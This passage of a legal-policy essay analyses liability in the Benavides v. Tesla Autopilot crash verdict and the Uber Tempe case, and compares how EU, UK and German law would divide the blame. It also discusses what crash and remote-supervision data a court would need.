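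The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot had also disabled automatic emergency braking (AEB). He never pressed the pedal more than 20%, and at that level Autopilot stays engaged. Tesla (2025) argued that AEB would not have helped in any case, because in 2019 such systems reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. The company said the car had detected the Tahoe in a "shadow mode" that collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer. It added that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms.

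The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because Autopilot worked on roads Tesla had not designed it for, did not make sure drivers paid attention, and did not brake for the hazards ahead. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, each of which locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. He often got round the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.

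Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely but expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. His testimony about that expectation helped bring the case to trial. The judge wrote that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that earlier Autopilot cases had not involved a victim outside the car.

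In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It set the damages at $59 million for Benavides's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. McGee had already settled, and Tesla had to pay only its own share:

0.33 × (59 + 70) = $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

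Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that such verdicts will discourage manufacturers from introducing safety features. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the company's total to about $170 million.

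### What the verdict means for overrides

Tesla's best argument is that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'". Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019. The judge excluded his daytime tests as too different from the crash, but let the jury hear about his night tests. Testing three models does not prove that no other car would have stopped, though the victims' lawyers did not name one that would have. The argument also does not address the complaints about where Autopilot worked and how it monitored drivers.

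The verdict shows that a driver who presses the accelerator may not bear all the blame, especially if the manufacturer could foresee that drivers would do so while relying on the automation. McGee's car stopped controlling its speed but kept steering, so it still behaved in part like a car that was driving itself. The verdict doesn't establish that a car must brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

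A designer can reduce this risk without removing the override. Kick-down, which can cancel emergency braking under UN Regulation 152, is at least a distinct action, but a light, minute-long press on the accelerator is poor evidence that the driver has noticed an obstacle. Emergency braking could stay active during such a press, and the car could sound a warning as soon as it detects something ahead. False alarms would still be a problem, as Tesla argues, but a needless warning does far less harm than needless braking.

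European law would divide the cost differently. Under the new directive, a manufacturer owes an injured person no less when someone else, such as the driver, was also at fault. If a court found the car defective, Benavides's family and Angulo could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to recover McGee's share from him. European awards are usually much smaller, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. In Germany, the victims could also claim from the car's keeper and from the driver, who would be liable unless he proved he was not at fault.

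In the UK, the driver of a car like McGee's would have no immunity, because driver assistance does not count as self-driving. His insurer would pay the victims, and they could also sue the manufacturer if they could prove a defect. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle without self-driving authorisation in a way likely to make drivers think it can drive itself. This is directly relevant to McGee's belief that his car would stop, and to names such as Autopilot, which NHTSA has called misleading.

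### Supervisors who absorb the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She is concerned that companies keep a human in the process partly so that someone else appears responsible when something goes wrong.

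The usual reply is that clear duties and proper training give the supervisor real control. Airline pilots also supervise automation, and few people think they are there to take the blame for its failures. On this view, a supervisor who knows what to check, has the information to check it and can stop the vehicle deserves blame for failing to act.

The prosecution of the Uber operator in Tempe is the best-known test of the two positions. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the television programme on her phone and was reading work messages on another. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

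Vasquez was partly responsible. Her job was clearly to watch the road, and an attentive person in her seat could probably have prevented the death or at least slowed the car. But Uber relied on her alone while its software suppressed emergency braking, and the company rarely checked whether operators were watching. People are bad at staying attentive over long, uneventful drives, and Uber did little to help her do so.

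Elish's concern is therefore justified in the criminal case, where the only person convicted was the one with the least influence over the design. But Uber settled the civil claim with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, and the *Benavides* jury assigned a third of the fault to the company whose system the careless driver had misused.

German law avoids part of the problem by not requiring supervisors to watch a driverless vehicle continuously and by having them judge a manoeuvre only when they have enough data. But the law only requires manufacturers to offer training, and good training doesn't help a supervisor who has ten seconds per request and a manager who measures speed. To decide whether the supervision was real, a court should ask what an ordinary, attentive person could have noticed and done with the same screen in the same time.

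### The records a court would need

Answering that question takes more than a recording of the crash. Section 1g(1) of the German Act lists 13 kinds of data that the keeper must store, but it covers only some of what a court would need:

| Record | What it would help to establish | German list |
|---|---|---|
| The command, its sender, and when it left, arrived and took effect | Whether the vehicle acted on outdated advice | Commands and information from outside (no. 13), connection delay (no. 7) |
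| The objects detected, with their distance, speed, class and confidence | Whether the vehicle knew of the danger | No separate entry |
| The pictures and labels on the operator's screen | Whether the operator could have noticed it | No separate entry |
| The rule and threshold behind obeying or refusing | Whether the decision followed the design | Software version (no. 5), but not the reason |
| Which safeguards were on or off, and what triggered them | Whether an override disabled a safeguard | Safety systems and their state (no. 8) |

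No. 13 is the most useful entry for a dispute about commands, because it would record even a wrong answer like the one in Austin. No. 8 covers whether emergency braking was still available, which the two sides disputed in *Benavides*.

The most serious gap in the evidence is what the operator saw on screen. The car's own recording may be sharp even though the operator saw a compressed, frozen or badly lit version. A court that watches only the car's recording could easily blame the operator for missing something that never appeared on the screen.

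The vehicle and the control centre also need synchronised clocks. If the clocks differ by half a second, an order to go may seem to have come after the pedestrian appeared when it actually came before. Memory is not a reliable substitute. After the Yaizu near-collision, the 747's captain remembered the traffic advisory and the start of his descent in the wrong order.

The keeper must record interventions by the supervisor, accidents, near misses, unplanned lane changes, swerves and malfunctions. People with a legal claim can demand this data from the keeper if they need it for a case about an accident involving the vehicle. This right is valuable, but the evidence stays with a company that may be the defendant.

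Crash data was also an issue in *Benavides*, where the victims' lawyers accused Tesla of withholding or destroying evidence from McGee's car. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla replied that the accusation was false and that the judge had already found neither bad faith nor harm to the victims' case. The new directive's presumption of a defect gives manufacturers a reason to preserve such data, but it applies only to evidence the defendant has. If a separate fleet company loses the operator's screen recording, the victim can't hold that against the manufacturer. An approval authority could close this gap by requiring both companies to deposit a copy of their data with an independent body immediately after a crash.
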